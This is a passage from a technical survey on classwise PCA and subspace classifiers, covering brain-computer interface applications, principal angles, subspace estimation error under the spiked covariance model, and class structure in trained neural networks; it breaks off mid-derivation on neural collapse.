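Das, Osechinskiy and Nenadic (2007), in *A Classwise PCA-based Recognition of Neural Data for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, ran a separate principal component analysis for each class to discard directions without useful information, then combined the remaining directions into a few features. In a fuller account, Das and Nenadic (2009) argued that a single subspace is inadequate when classes overlap heavily.

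*Functional Classwise Principal Component Analysis* (Chatterjee, Mazumder and Das, 2021) gives the projection and the decision rule for a later version of the method that treats each trial as a smooth curve. For ordinary vectors, with the discriminant transform the Irvine researchers normally add, the procedure has four steps.

1. For each class i, subtract the class mean m_i from the class's trials and compute their principal components. Keep the components with the largest eigenvalues.
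2. Add the directions from the class means to the overall mean, m − m₁, …, m − m_{c−1}, where c is the number of classes. Make the whole set orthonormal and place it in the columns of a matrix E_i.
3. Project the training trials of every class into this space, as E_iᵀ(x − m_i). Then fit a discriminant transform T_i, which reduces them to a few features, often only one.
4. For a new trial x, compute the features v_i = T_iE_iᵀ(x − m_i) in each class's space. In each space, calculate the probability of every class given those features. Assign x to the class with the highest probability found in any of the spaces.

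The first step reduces the number of dimensions enough to make the later steps possible. In a worked example, *Classwise Principal Component Analysis* (Nenadic, 2010) uses 20 images per class, each with 8,991 pixels, and keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed the average of the non-zero ones. Twenty images vary around their mean in at most 19 independent directions, and the eigenvalues can't all be above their own average, so at most 18 components are kept per class. Adding the difference between the two class means gives a space of at most 19 dimensions, small enough for 40 training images to yield an invertible scatter matrix.

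The second step is necessary because the components of one class contain no information about where the other classes are. Suppose class A varies mainly along the first of three axes, and its mean differs from class B's by (1, 0, 2). If we keep only A's first component, the distance between the means shrinks from about 2.24 to 1. The Gram–Schmidt process, which makes a set of vectors orthonormal one at a time, subtracts from (1, 0, 2) its projection onto the first axis, leaving (0, 0, 2), and scales the result to (0, 0, 1). With this vector added, A's space consists of the first and third axes and preserves the full distance between the means.

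This also addresses a concern from Zhang and Sim's analysis. By the criterion J, the best directions are those in which the class means differ and the classes have no internal spread. Selecting directions by eigenvalue alone would tend to discard these, because it removes directions without spread first. Adding the mean differences restores the separation between the means. Only c − 1 of them are needed, because the last one follows from the others.

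In the third step, ordinary discriminant analysis works again because the space is small. The Irvine group often replaces it with approximate information discriminant analysis, which looks for the features that share the most information with the class labels.

The probabilities in the last step come from Bayes' rule. The classifier models the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean η_k, and all the clouds in a space share one covariance matrix Σ. If π_k is the share of training trials in class k, the probability of class k given the features v is

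P(k | v) = π_k exp(−½(v − η_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − η_k)) / Σ_l π_l exp(−½(v − η_l)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − η_l))

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. Suppose a trial has probabilities of 0.1 for class A and 0.9 for class B in A's space, and 0.4 and 0.6 in B's. The highest of the four is 0.9, so the trial goes to class B, on the strength of its position in A's space. The rule has no protection against a space whose probabilities are too extreme, which can easily happen after fitting to a few dozen trials.

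Within each space, the features are a linear function of the trial, apart from the subtraction of a mean. The method uses the space with the highest probability for each trial, so it divides the original data space into regions and applies a different linear map in each, hence the name "piecewise linear feature space". This lets it fit two classes that spread in different directions, whereas a single linear map would be a compromise between them.

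### Probability instead of angle

Like the minimum-angle rule and CLAFIC, classwise PCA computes principal components separately for each class, but it classifies differently. Under the minimum-angle rule, class A's subspace provides evidence only about class A, whereas classwise PCA projects the training trials of all classes into that subspace and compares the classes there.

The features keep their sign, so x and −x can go to different classes, and doubling x may change its class. The final Bayes classifier also gives a probability for each decision, which proved valuable for a device that has to respond continuously.

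### From recordings to moving legs

Nenadic's worked example uses artificial images of the letters I and K. Pixel values in the clean letters run from 0 to 255, and he adds noise with a standard deviation of 1,000, which makes most of the images unrecognisable to the eye. After fitting to 20 images of each letter, the method correctly identifies all 100 new images of I and 97 of 100 new images of K. Arranged as an image, the fitted weights show a "<" shape, the strokes that K has and I lacks. The method succeeds because it combines a little evidence from each of many pixels. Brain recordings are harder to classify, partly because EEG signals can change quickly over time and especially between sessions, as Lotte and colleagues point out.

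The 2007 paper tested the method on human EEG and intracranial recordings and reported a significant improvement over standard methods based on discriminant analysis. In *Mental State Estimation for Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Das, Rizzuto and Nenadic (2009) decoded four mental states from the ECoG of six people with epilepsy during a task that involved remembering and reaching.

Wang and colleagues used classwise PCA to let people move through a virtual landscape by imagining walking. Eight of the nine participants were able-bodied and one was paralysed by a spinal cord injury. Each participant alternated between relaxing and imagining walking every 30 seconds for ten minutes. The researchers dropped the first eight seconds of every period and cut the rest into trials. Classwise PCA and a discriminant transform then reduced each trial from roughly 1,000 numbers to one feature.

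In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some trials for testing, accuracy averaged 77.2 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. It ranged from 64.3 percent to 94.5 percent, and the participant with the spinal cord injury had the highest score. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same cross-validated accuracy to choose the frequency range and the discriminant transform, and because trials from the same 30-second period could be split between the training and test sets.

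The live test doesn't have this weakness. Participants had to walk a character along a line of ten figures and stand still beside each for at least two seconds. The character started walking when the average probability of "walking" over the last 1.5 seconds rose above one threshold, and stopped when it fell below a lower one (0.91 and 0.53 for one participant). Between the two thresholds, the character kept doing what it was already doing, so it didn't start or stop with every small fluctuation in the signal.

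| | Successful stops out of 10 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine participants | 8.5 | 303 |
| Best participant | 9.3 | 229 |
| One person with a joystick | 9.4 | 205 |

As a control, the researchers simulated a player whose probabilities were random numbers. Participants' results differed significantly from the simulation's in 44 of 45 sessions, but only two of the nine participants beat it on both successful stops and time. The simulated player sometimes made more successful stops than the person because it crept forward so slowly. Participants instead walked briskly between stops, and they clearly had some control.

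The participant who did best in the live test had one of the lowest cross-validation accuracies, at 64.5 percent. Across participants, the live results accounted for only 21 percent of the variation in offline accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that people adjust their mental strategy once they can see its effect. If so, success with the device depends on both the person and the decoder, and accuracy on recorded trials is the better guide to what the decoder can extract from the signal alone.

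The fitted weights also showed which electrodes mattered. For the able-bodied participants, these were towards the sides of the head, over areas associated with the hands and arms. For the participant with the spinal cord injury, they were near the middle, over areas associated with the legs. The researchers suspect that the able-bodied participants mostly imagined swinging their arms. A decoder that separates "walking" from "resting" may therefore rely on something other than leg movements.

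The Irvine group used essentially the same decoder in later systems. *Operation of a brain-computer interface walking simulator* extended the virtual walk to more people with spinal cord injuries. In *Brain-Computer Interface Controlled Robotic Gait Orthosis* (2012), two people controlled a machine that moved their legs. Offline accuracy was 94.8 percent for one and 77.8 percent for the other, and the correlation between the on-screen instructions and the machine's walking averaged 0.81. Muscle activity during these walks resembled that of people who stayed passive while the machine moved their legs, so the participants weren't moving their own legs.

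The group also connected a decoder to a device that stimulates the leg muscles electrically. One participant with a spinal cord injury used it to complete 30 overground walking tests, with a harness supporting part of their weight. The system never missed an attempt to walk, but it sometimes triggered steps at the wrong moment. Systems like these show that the method can run a real device in real time, but with one or two users each, they provide little evidence of how many patients could learn to use one.

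### Common spatial patterns and the Fukunaga–Koontz transform

Classwise PCA analyses each class alone and compares the classes afterwards. The Fukunaga–Koontz transform, designed for two classes, analyses them jointly from the start. Zhang and Sim derive it from the autocorrelation matrices S₁ and S₂ of the two classes. The first step is to write their sum in terms of its eigenvectors, S₁ + S₂ = UDUᵀ, keeping only those with non-zero eigenvalues. The matrix P = UD^(−1/2) then rescales the data so that the sum becomes the identity matrix:

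PᵀS₁P + PᵀS₂P = I

Let v be an eigenvector of the first term with eigenvalue λ. The second term equals I minus the first, so multiplying it by v gives (1 − λ)v. The two classes therefore share all their eigenvectors. The two eigenvalues for each eigenvector add up to 1, so the strongest direction for one class is the weakest for the other.

A small example shows how the Fukunaga–Koontz transform differs from finding components class by class. Suppose class A has average squared values of 90 and 8 along two axes, and class B has 90 and 2. The first component of both classes lies along the first axis, where their values are identical, so a method that kept one component per class could not distinguish them. The Fukunaga–Koontz transform divides each value by the total for its axis. This gives both classes 0.5 on the first axis, but gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 on the second, so the transform picks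 the second axis.

Common spatial patterns apply this calculation to EEG. When someone imagines moving a hand, rhythms between roughly 8 and 30 cycles per second weaken over the motor area on the opposite side of the brain. Because a rhythm swings above and below zero, weakening lowers its variance but hardly changes its average. *Real-Time EEG Analysis with Subject-Specific Spatial Patterns* (Guger, Ramoser and Pfurtscheller, 2000) used this change in variance to tell imagined movements of the left and right hands apart.

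They computed the covariance matrix of the signals from 27 electrodes separately for left-hand and right-hand trials, then diagonalised the two matrices together. This gave 27 weighted combinations of the electrodes, ordered from the highest to the lowest ratio of left-hand to right-hand variance. They kept the first two and the last two. They then scaled the four variances over one second to adjust for overall signal strength, and used their logarithms as inputs to a linear classifier.

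Common spatial patterns largely avoid the problem of having too few trials. The covariance matrix here has only 27 rows and columns, and every time point in a recording contributes to it, so one second provides 128 measurements. Neighbouring measurements are similar and therefore not fully independent, but there are still plenty. Classwise PCA gets only one example from each trial, because it puts all of the trial's electrodes and frequency bands into one long vector. This lets it find patterns that combine several frequencies, whereas Guger and colleagues merged theirs into one broad band. Their common spatial patterns were also very sensitive to bad data. A single trial in which the person moved could badly distort the patterns, so they checked every training trial by eye.

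Three people who had taken part in earlier experiments used the system over three days. In the first session with feedback, the error rate was 18.8 percent for one person and about 50 percent, no better than guessing, for the other two. By the last session, the rates had fallen to 1.8, 6.8 and 14 percent. Each figure is for the best moment within the trial, and the improvement reflects both the participants' practice and the researchers' updates to the patterns. These results are not comparable with the Irvine group's 77 percent, since most of the Irvine participants were beginners and the task was different.

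In simulations by Chatterjee and colleagues, classwise PCA did barely better than chance when the classes differed only in variance. The simulated random paths had the same average course in both classes but half the standard deviation in one of them, and classwise PCA classified 54.4 percent correctly. A likely reason is that the Bayes classifier in the last step assumes that all classes have the same covariance and so depends on differences between their means. The Irvine group's inputs avoid this problem because the strength of a signal in a frequency band is an average of squared values, so a change in the variance of the raw signal becomes a change in the mean of the input.

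The standard form of common spatial patterns compares only two classes. Dornhege, Blankertz and colleagues extended it to more than two in *Increase Information Transfer Rates in BCI by CSP Extension to Multi-class*. Classwise PCA handles any number of classes without modification.

### Use since 2020

Classwise PCA is still in use, but it hasn't replaced common spatial patterns for decoding imagined movement. In 2022, *Optimizing Motor Imagery Parameters for Robotic Arm Control by Brain-Computer Interface* described common spatial patterns as a frequently used method for that purpose.

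Recent uses of classwise PCA are mostly in experiments on perception and choice. *How Our Perception and Confidence Are Altered Using Decision Cues* applied it to EEG in 2020, and *Wisdom of crowds benefits perceptual decision making across difficulty levels* did so in 2021. In 2023, *Reversing food preference through multisensory exposure* used it to distinguish EEG recorded before and after people were exposed to a food. These studies use the classifier's accuracy as evidence of whether brain activity contains information about the experimental condition, rather than using the classifier to control a device.

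Chatterjee and colleagues compared classwise PCA with newer methods on ten public collections of time series, including heart recordings and the light spectra of foods. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was more accurate than classwise PCA on all ten. So was their functional version of classwise PCA, which fits a smooth curve to each series and then computes the components of the curves. On spectra of beef in five classes, with 30 training examples in total, classwise PCA scored 47.6 percent, the random forest 55.2 percent and the functional version 78.2 percent. Smoothing removes noise and leaves far fewer numbers to fit, which probably explains much of the gain. Smoothing only works if the measurements have a natural order, such as time or wavelength.

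The advantage was smaller on brain signals. Seventeen people looked at pictures of faces and cars, and the functional version used the signal from a single EEG electrode to classify which they were seeing. It was right 60.5 percent of the time, the best result among the ten methods but only about ten points above chance. Chatterjee and colleagues list two drawbacks of fitting each class separately. The number of spaces grows with the number of classes, and a class with few examples may get an unreliable covariance estimate, which can make the results unstable.

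## When class subspaces separate the classes and when they fail

A subspace fitted to few examples is likely to be unreliable, and even a perfectly accurate one can't distinguish its class from another whose subspace is nearly the same. We therefore need to know how far apart subspaces must be for a given amount of noise, and how closely a fitted subspace matches the true one.

### Principal angles

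One angle describes the tilt between two lines, but two planes need two angles. The mutual subspace method uses the first principal angle, θ₁, which is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest such angle among vectors at right angles to the pair that forms θ₁. Later angles follow the same rule, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions, so a plane and a five-dimensional subspace have two. Each angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and the number of angles equal to zero is the number of dimensions the subspaces share.

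If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are cos θ₁, cos θ₂ and so on, so the angles can be computed without a search. A unit vector in the first subspace can be written as U₁a and one in the second as U₂b, where a and b have length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is aᵀ(U₁ᵀU₂)b, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of U₁ᵀU₂. Each later singular value is the largest value possible when a is orthogonal to every earlier a, and b to every earlier b.

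In the CLAFIC example, class A is the plane spanned by the first two axes and class B is the plane spanned by the last two. If the software returns (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1)/√2 as the basis for B, the rows of U_AᵀU_B are (0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The singular values of this matrix are 1 and 0, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, not the 45 degrees you would get by treating the 0.71 entries as cosines of the principal angles. The planes share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular. *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection* (Chandak and Yun, 2026) proves that the singular values are the same for every choice of orthonormal bases, even when the subspaces have different dimensions.

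### The Gaussian model behind the subspace rule

Quadratic discriminant analysis is the full Gaussian classifier, with a separate mean m_c and covariance matrix Σ_c for each class. If π_c is the share of examples in class c, the rule assigns x to the class with the smallest value of

Q_c(x) = (x − m_c)ᵀΣ_c⁻¹(x − m_c) + ln det Σ_c − 2 ln π_c

On Gaussian data, no classifier makes fewer errors than quadratic discriminant analysis with accurate means, covariances and class proportions. Accurate covariances are hard to get because each matrix has so many separate entries, about 2.1 million for vectors of 2,048 numbers.

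Probabilistic principal component analysis needs far fewer. In *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, Tipping and Bishop model each example as the mean, plus a random point in a low-dimensional subspace, plus noise of equal variance σ² in every direction. The covariance then has a few large eigenvalues, and all the others equal σ². The leading principal components span the best-fitting subspace, and the average of the discarded eigenvalues is the best estimate of σ². They tested this on 38 examples of virus data with 18 measurements each. Their measure of prediction error was 14.8 with two components, 18.6 for a model with equal variance in every direction, and 3,193.5 for an unrestricted covariance matrix.

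Tipping and Bishop suggested fitting one probabilistic PCA model to each class. Their companion paper, *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers* (1999), contrasts this with Oja's subspace classifiers, which give no probabilities of class membership. *Parsimonious Mahalanobis Kernel for the Classification of High Dimensional Data* (2012) explains a related model, high-dimensional discriminant analysis (HDDA), which lets the subspace dimension differ between classes.

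The subspace rule follows from putting this covariance into Q_c. Let u₁, …, u_k be the class's basis vectors, and let λ_i be the variance along u_i in excess of the noise. The inverse of the covariance matrix is

Σ_c⁻¹ = (1/σ²) [I − Σ λ_i/(λ_i + σ²) u_iu_iᵀ]

Multiplying Q_c by σ² doesn't change which class wins if all classes have the same σ², and it gives

σ²Q_c(x) = ‖x − m_c‖² − Σ λ_i/(λ_i + σ²) (u_iᵀ(x − m_c))² + σ²(ln det Σ_c − 2 ln π_c)

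The Mie and Nagoya researchers used this score without the last term and with a constant δ in place of σ². As σ² shrinks to zero, every fraction approaches 1 and the last term vanishes, which leaves CLAFIC-µ, or CLAFIC if the class means are zero. The Gaussian density is undefined at σ² = 0, so the subspace rule is a limit of Gaussian classifiers and has no probability model of its own.

CLAFIC makes exactly the same decisions as quadratic discriminant analysis at any noise level if the class means are zero, the classes are equally common, their subspaces have the same number of dimensions, and every λ_i has the same value. Under these conditions, the fractions are all equal and the last term is the same for every class.

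In other cases, the subspace rule discards useful information about each class's spread and frequency. Take two classes in the plane, both centred on the origin. Class A has variance 100 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, while class B has variance 0.1 horizontally and 1 vertically. The point (1, 0.9) has projections of length 1 onto A's horizontal line and 0.9 onto B's vertical line, so the subspace rule picks A. With equally common classes, Q is about 10.4 for A and 8.5 for B, so quadratic discriminant analysis picks B. Members of A typically lie about ten units from the origin, so a point this close would be unusual for them. If A were ten times as common as B, the term for class size would change the choice made by quadratic discriminant analysis to A, while the subspace rule picks A in both situations.

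The subspace rule also loses most of the information in the class means. If one class clusters tightly around (3, 0) and another around (6, 0), both have the horizontal line as their first uncentred component, so the rule can't separate them. Quadratic discriminant analysis can separate them easily.

### How error depends on the angles

Huang, Qiu and Calderbank (2015), in *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification*, worked out how principal angles affect the error rate. They assume two equally common classes with zero means, each a Gaussian cloud around a subspace of the same dimension, with the same noise variance σ² in every direction. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the more probable class, still makes errors where the clouds overlap. Its error rate has no simple formula, so Huang and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya bound:

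error ≤ ½ [det((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2) / √(det Σ₁ det Σ₂)]^(−1/2)

The bound compares the volume of the averaged cloud with the volumes of the separate ones. It becomes simple when all signal directions have the same variance λ above the noise. Writing s for λ/σ², the strength of the signal relative to the noise, we get

error ≤ ½ Π [1 + s² sin²θ_i / (4(1 + s))]^(−1/2)

with one factor for each principal angle. These are also the conditions under which CLAFIC is the optimal classifier, so the bound applies to both.

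If the noise is tiny, s is huge and the 1 inside each bracket hardly matters, so the bound is inversely proportional to the product of the sines. If s is small, the product of the brackets is approximately 1 plus a multiple of the sum of the squared sines. Huang and colleagues prove that the bound depends on the same two quantities when the signal variances differ.

The product appears because, with little noise, the classifier misclassifies an example only when its coordinates are small along every direction that separates the classes. For each direction, the probability of a small enough coordinate is roughly proportional to σ/(√λ sin θ_i), and these probabilities multiply. With a lot of noise, no single direction identifies the class reliably, and the weak evidence from each direction adds up.

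The two quantities can rank pairs of subspaces differently. Compare two planes at angles of 90 and 10 degrees with two planes at angles of 45 and 45 degrees:

| | 90° and 10° | 45° and 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Product of sines | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Sum of squared sines | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Error bound at s = 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Error bound at s = 100 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| Error bound at s = 10 | 26.7% | 23.4% |
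| Error bound at s = 0.5 | 48.96% | 48.98% |

The second pair is better by the product and the first is better by the sum, and the order of the bounds switches at s ≈ 1.06. Below that point, both bounds are so close to 50 percent, the error rate of guessing, that the difference between them does not matter in practice. In this example, the product is therefore the better guide whenever the bound is low enough to indicate a useful classifier.

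A principal angle of zero would make the product zero, so Huang and colleagues leave shared directions out of it. Each shared direction still makes the error fall more slowly as the noise shrinks. They simulated two pairs of planes with the same sum of squared sines, one with principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees and the other with two angles of 45 degrees. When the noise is already very small, halving its standard deviation halves the error bound for the first pair and quarters it for the second. The simulated error rate also fell faster for the second pair, though the two pairs differed little at high noise levels. If the subspaces coincide, some error remains however small the noise becomes.

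The nearest-subspace rule doesn't require Gaussian classes, so Huang and colleagues also analysed it for classes with any distribution within their subspaces. Let α_i be an example's coordinates along the principal vectors of its own subspace. Without noise, its squared projection onto that subspace is Σ α_i², and its squared projection onto the other is Σ cos²θ_i α_i². The gap between them is Σ sin²θ_i α_i², and for small noise the probability of error is at most about

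½ exp(−Σ sin²θ_i α_i² / 8σ²)

For a single example, the squared sines add up, each weighted by the example's squared coordinate in that direction. Averaging this expression over Gaussian coordinates turns the sum back into a product, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

The weights matter a great deal when the angles between two planes are 90 and 10 degrees. With σ² = 0.01, the error bound for an example of length 1 is about 0.0002 percent if it lies entirely along the 90-degree direction and 34 percent if it lies entirely along the 10-degree direction. When both angles are 45 degrees, the bound is 0.1 percent in either direction. Huang and colleagues confirmed the effect on simulated planes at 30 and 60 degrees, where the rule made fewer errors when examples had their larger coordinate along the 60-degree direction. In uncentred subspaces, much of an example's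 length often lies along its class mean, so a small angle between two subspaces does less harm if the class means point in clearly different directions.

All of this assumes equal noise in every direction. If some directions are noisier, class separation depends on the angles between the subspaces after whitening, which rescales the data to make the noise equal. *Detection Theory for Union of Subspaces* (2017) proves that a lower bound on the probability of correct classification rises as these angles grow. Two subspaces that are far apart before whitening may therefore be hard to distinguish if they differ mainly in a noisy direction.

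Huang and colleagues used their results to design TRAIT, a linear transformation that widens the angles before classification. It brings dot products between examples of different classes as close to zero as possible while keeping those within a class nearly unchanged. With the nearest-subspace rule, TRAIT raised accuracy on three sets of face photographs taken from varying viewpoints, from 74.6 to 76.1 percent on PIE, from 96.1 to 97.9 percent on UMIST and from 95.5 to 97.0 percent on ORL. These gains are in the expected direction but small. On ORL, which has about 200 test images, TRAIT classified three more photographs correctly.

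### Errors in the estimated subspace

The results so far assume that the true subspaces are known, but a real classifier has to estimate them. *Mismatch in the Classification of Linear Subspaces* (2015) gives conditions under which classification stays reliable even when the assumed subspaces differ from the true ones. The likely size of this difference depends on the number of dimensions and examples.

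The standard model for this question is the spiked covariance model, which has the same form as probabilistic principal component analysis. The noise has variance 1 in every direction, and a few signal directions have a larger variance of 1 + s. Let p be the number of dimensions, n the number of examples and g = p/n. As p and n grow together, the squared cosine between a true signal direction and its estimate approaches

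cos²θ = (1 − g/s²) / (1 + g/s) if s > √g, and 0 otherwise

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) credits versions of this result to Johnstone and Lu, Nadler, and Paul. *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that below the threshold, the estimate ends up at right angles to the true direction, so it is no better than a random one.

Suppose a layer outputs 2,048 numbers and a class has 6,000 examples, so that g is about 0.341. For a signal with s = 2, whose direction has three times the variance of the noise, the numerator is 0.915 and the denominator 1.171. The squared cosine is 0.781 and the error about 28 degrees. The same calculation for other signal strengths, and for a class with a tenth as many examples, gives these errors:

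| Signal strength s | 6,000 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90° | 90° |
| 1 | 46° | 90° |
| 2 | 28° | 77° |
| 20 | 8° | 23° |

The threshold arises because noise variance looks uneven across directions in a finite sample. The true variance is 1 in every noise direction, but with 6,000 examples the sample variances along the noise components range from about 0.17 to 2.51. A signal with s = 2 has a sample variance of about 3.5, above that range. At s = √g, the signal's sample variance falls to the top of the noise range, and principal component analysis can no longer distinguish it from noise. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that with finite numbers of examples and dimensions, the probability of losing the signal rises gradually rather than abruptly.

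For strong signals the formula simplifies to tan²θ ≈ p/(ns), so a signal ten times stronger gives the same error with a tenth of the examples. With only 20 examples in 2,048 dimensions and a signal of s = 100, the estimated direction is off by about 45 degrees. The size of this angle is predictable, but not which way the estimate tilts. *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013) describes the estimates as lying on a cone around the true direction.

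The direction of the class mean is easier to estimate. The squared distance between the average of n examples and the true mean is about p/n. If the true mean has squared length s, the angle θ between them satisfies tan²θ ≈ g/s. For s = 2 and 6,000 examples, this gives 22 degrees instead of 28, and the estimate has no threshold below which it becomes worthless. These figures all assume correct labels. Wrong labels add further error by mixing in examples from other classes.

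Estimation error also makes the angles between classes look larger than they are. *High-Dimensional Quadratic Discriminant Analysis under Spiked Covariance Model* (Sifaou, Kammoun and Alouini, 2020) shows that the cosine between the estimated signal directions of two classes is the true cosine multiplied by a factor less than 1. This factor is the square root of the product of the two classes' squared cosines from the formula above. With s = 2 and 6,000 examples in each class, it is 0.781, so two classes with the same signal direction would appear to be 39 degrees apart. Principal angles between fitted subspaces can therefore make classes look well separated when they aren't, especially when signals are weak and classes are small. Dividing the measured cosine by the factor corrects the error.

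Sifaou and colleagues used such corrections to build a version of quadratic discriminant analysis that gives each estimated component its own weight. They tested it on EEG recordings of 178 measurements each, to tell whether the person's eyes were open or closed. With 200 training examples, their method misclassified 27.0 percent, against 33.7 percent for an ordinary regularised version. A linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, misclassified 48.5 percent, hardly better than guessing. This suggests that the classes differ mainly in their covariances, which a flat boundary can't exploit. A support vector machine with a curved boundary misclassified 38.9 percent, but with 2,000 examples its error fell to 27.0 percent, close to the 26.7 percent of their method. The comparison didn't include an unweighted subspace rule, so we can't tell how much the weights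 contribute. *Spectrally-Corrected and Regularized QDA Classifier for Spiked Covariance Model* (2025) takes a similar approach, keeping the sample components as directions but correcting their eigenvalues.

*Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (2025) gives a bound that links a probe's misclassification to the error in its estimated subspace. The bound requires a number of examples that grows with the inverse square of an eigenvalue gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number. The proof assumes that small errors in the subspace cause only small increases in misclassification.

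### Keeping 99 percent of the variance

A variance threshold counts sample variance from signal and noise alike. In the example with 2,048 dimensions and 6,000 examples, the component for a signal of s = 2 accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the total, so a 99 percent threshold can be reached only by including noise components. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes how the sample variances of pure noise are distributed, implies that this threshold would keep about 1,950 of the 2,048 components, nearly all of them random directions.

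This can ruin the classifier. Suppose two classes have one signal direction each, at right angles, and a test example lies 10 units along its own class's direction, with noise of variance 1 in each of the 2,048 dimensions. If each class subspace consists of the signal direction and 19 random ones, the squared projection onto the correct subspace is larger by 99 on average, with a standard deviation of 22, so errors are extremely rare. If each subspace has 1,950 dimensions instead, both contain almost the whole space. The average difference shrinks to about 5, with a standard deviation of 20, and the classifier mislabels about 40 percent of such examples.

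Equal noise in every direction is the worst case for a variance threshold. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, a 99 percent threshold may require only a few dozen components. If the data are uncentred, the class mean counts towards the variance explained, so the threshold can also be reached with too few components. The same threshold can therefore produce very different classifiers on different layers, so the number of components should be reported with it.

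Chandak and Yun propose a rule based on how well each direction has been estimated. They measure the distance between the fitted and true subspaces by

|d₁ − d₂| + 2 Σ sin²θ_i

where d₁ and d₂ are the two dimensions. Each added component increases this distance by 1 and reduces it by twice the squared cosine between the component and the true signal direction. A component therefore helps only if its squared cosine is above one half, which means an error of less than 45 degrees. With 2,048 dimensions and 6,000 examples, that requires s to be above about 1.01. Signals between 0.58 and 1.01 are detectable, but including them takes the fitted subspace further from the true one.

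The true subspace is unknown, so Chandak and Yun split the examples at random into two halves, fit components to each half and check how well the two sets agree. Real signal directions tend to appear in both halves, while noise directions from independent samples are nearly perpendicular. An equal split gives the best agreement, but halving the examples raises the detection threshold from √g to √(2g). In the running example, the two estimates of a signal with s = 2 would be about 52 degrees apart, even though the estimate from all 6,000 examples is 28 degrees from the truth. Chandak and Yun therefore adjust the penalty for extra dimensions to make up for the split. Like a variance threshold, their method can still keep a direction that all the classes share.

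## Class directions observed in trained networks, 2011 to 2024

Class subspaces work best when each class has a strong direction of its own and varies little around it. Between 2011 and 2024, researchers found that training tends to arrange the activations in a network's last layers roughly this way. Most wanted to understand what hidden layers do, and some used the arrangement to detect inputs that belong to no known class.

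### Fewer components in later layers

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, measured how many principal components a simple classifier needs at each layer. They used kernel principal component analysis, which replaces the dot product between two examples with another measure of similarity and can therefore capture curved patterns. For activation vectors h and h′, their measure was

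k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity between two vectors is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The method computes this similarity for every pair of examples and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting table. The first d eigenvectors give each example d coordinates. A linear classifier fitted to those coordinates has error e(d), which is low even for small d in a well-organised layer.

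The networks had three layers and were trained on 10,000 digits from MNIST and on 10,000 grey-scale photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. For the same number of components, the error was lower in later layers, so training had moved information about the classes into the leading components. On the digits, a plain network began separating the classes in its first layer, while a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, separated them mostly in its last layers.

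These networks were tiny by current standards, and the components came from all the classes together, not from each class separately. The researchers also analysed the same 10,000 images they had used for training, so the results are weaker evidence of how a network arranges new images.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted an ordinary linear classifier to each layer. For an activation vector h, their probe computes one score per class, z = Wh + b, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

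p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Fitting adjusts W and b in small steps to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum, so a poor result is due to the layer, not the starting point.

In ResNet-50, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet, the probes' error on new images fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent after the last block of layers. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (the output of one filter) over the whole image. The number of channels grows with depth, so later probes had more numbers to work with:

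| Numbers available to the probe | Error from first to last block of that size |
|---|---|
| 3 (the input) | 99% |
| 256 | 94% to 88% |
| 512 | 87% to 76% |
| 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

Some of the improvement from one row to the next may come from using more numbers. But within a row the count is fixed and the error still falls with depth, by 26 percentage points in the row for 1,024, so the classes do become easier to separate. Training doesn't directly optimize for this, because the loss depends only on the network's final output.

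Depth can lower probe error even without training. In a small digit network with random weights, the error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent over the layers. Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped half.

Early layers of a large network can output millions of numbers, and a probe with that many inputs can memorise its training examples. Alain and Bengio cited the finding that very large models can fit random labels on ImageNet, and warned that "the probe measurements would be entirely meaningless in that situation". The remark comes from a passage about reducing a probe's inputs, so it most plainly means that an overfitted probe measures nothing. Ketha and Ramaswamy later read it more broadly, as an argument against probing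 networks that have memorised wrong labels, and tested that reading with class subspaces. On either reading, the warning matters less when researchers test the probe on new, correctly labelled examples, because memorising wrong labels doesn't help with those.

### Neural collapse

A more exact description of the last hidden layer came from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They studied what happens when training continues after the network already classifies practically every training example correctly. Let μ_c be the mean activation vector of class c, μ_G the mean over all examples and m_c = μ_c − μ_G the centred class mean. With C classes of equal size, training moves the last hidden layer towards four properties:

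1. The spread within each class shrinks to zero, so that all training examples of a class have the same activation vector.
2. The centred class means have equal lengths, and every pair of them forms the same angle.
3. The output layer's weight vector for each class points in the direction of that class's centred mean.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the activation vector.

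The second property leaves only one possible angle. Scale the centred means to length 1 and let q be the cosine between any two of them. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. Centred means always add up to zero, so

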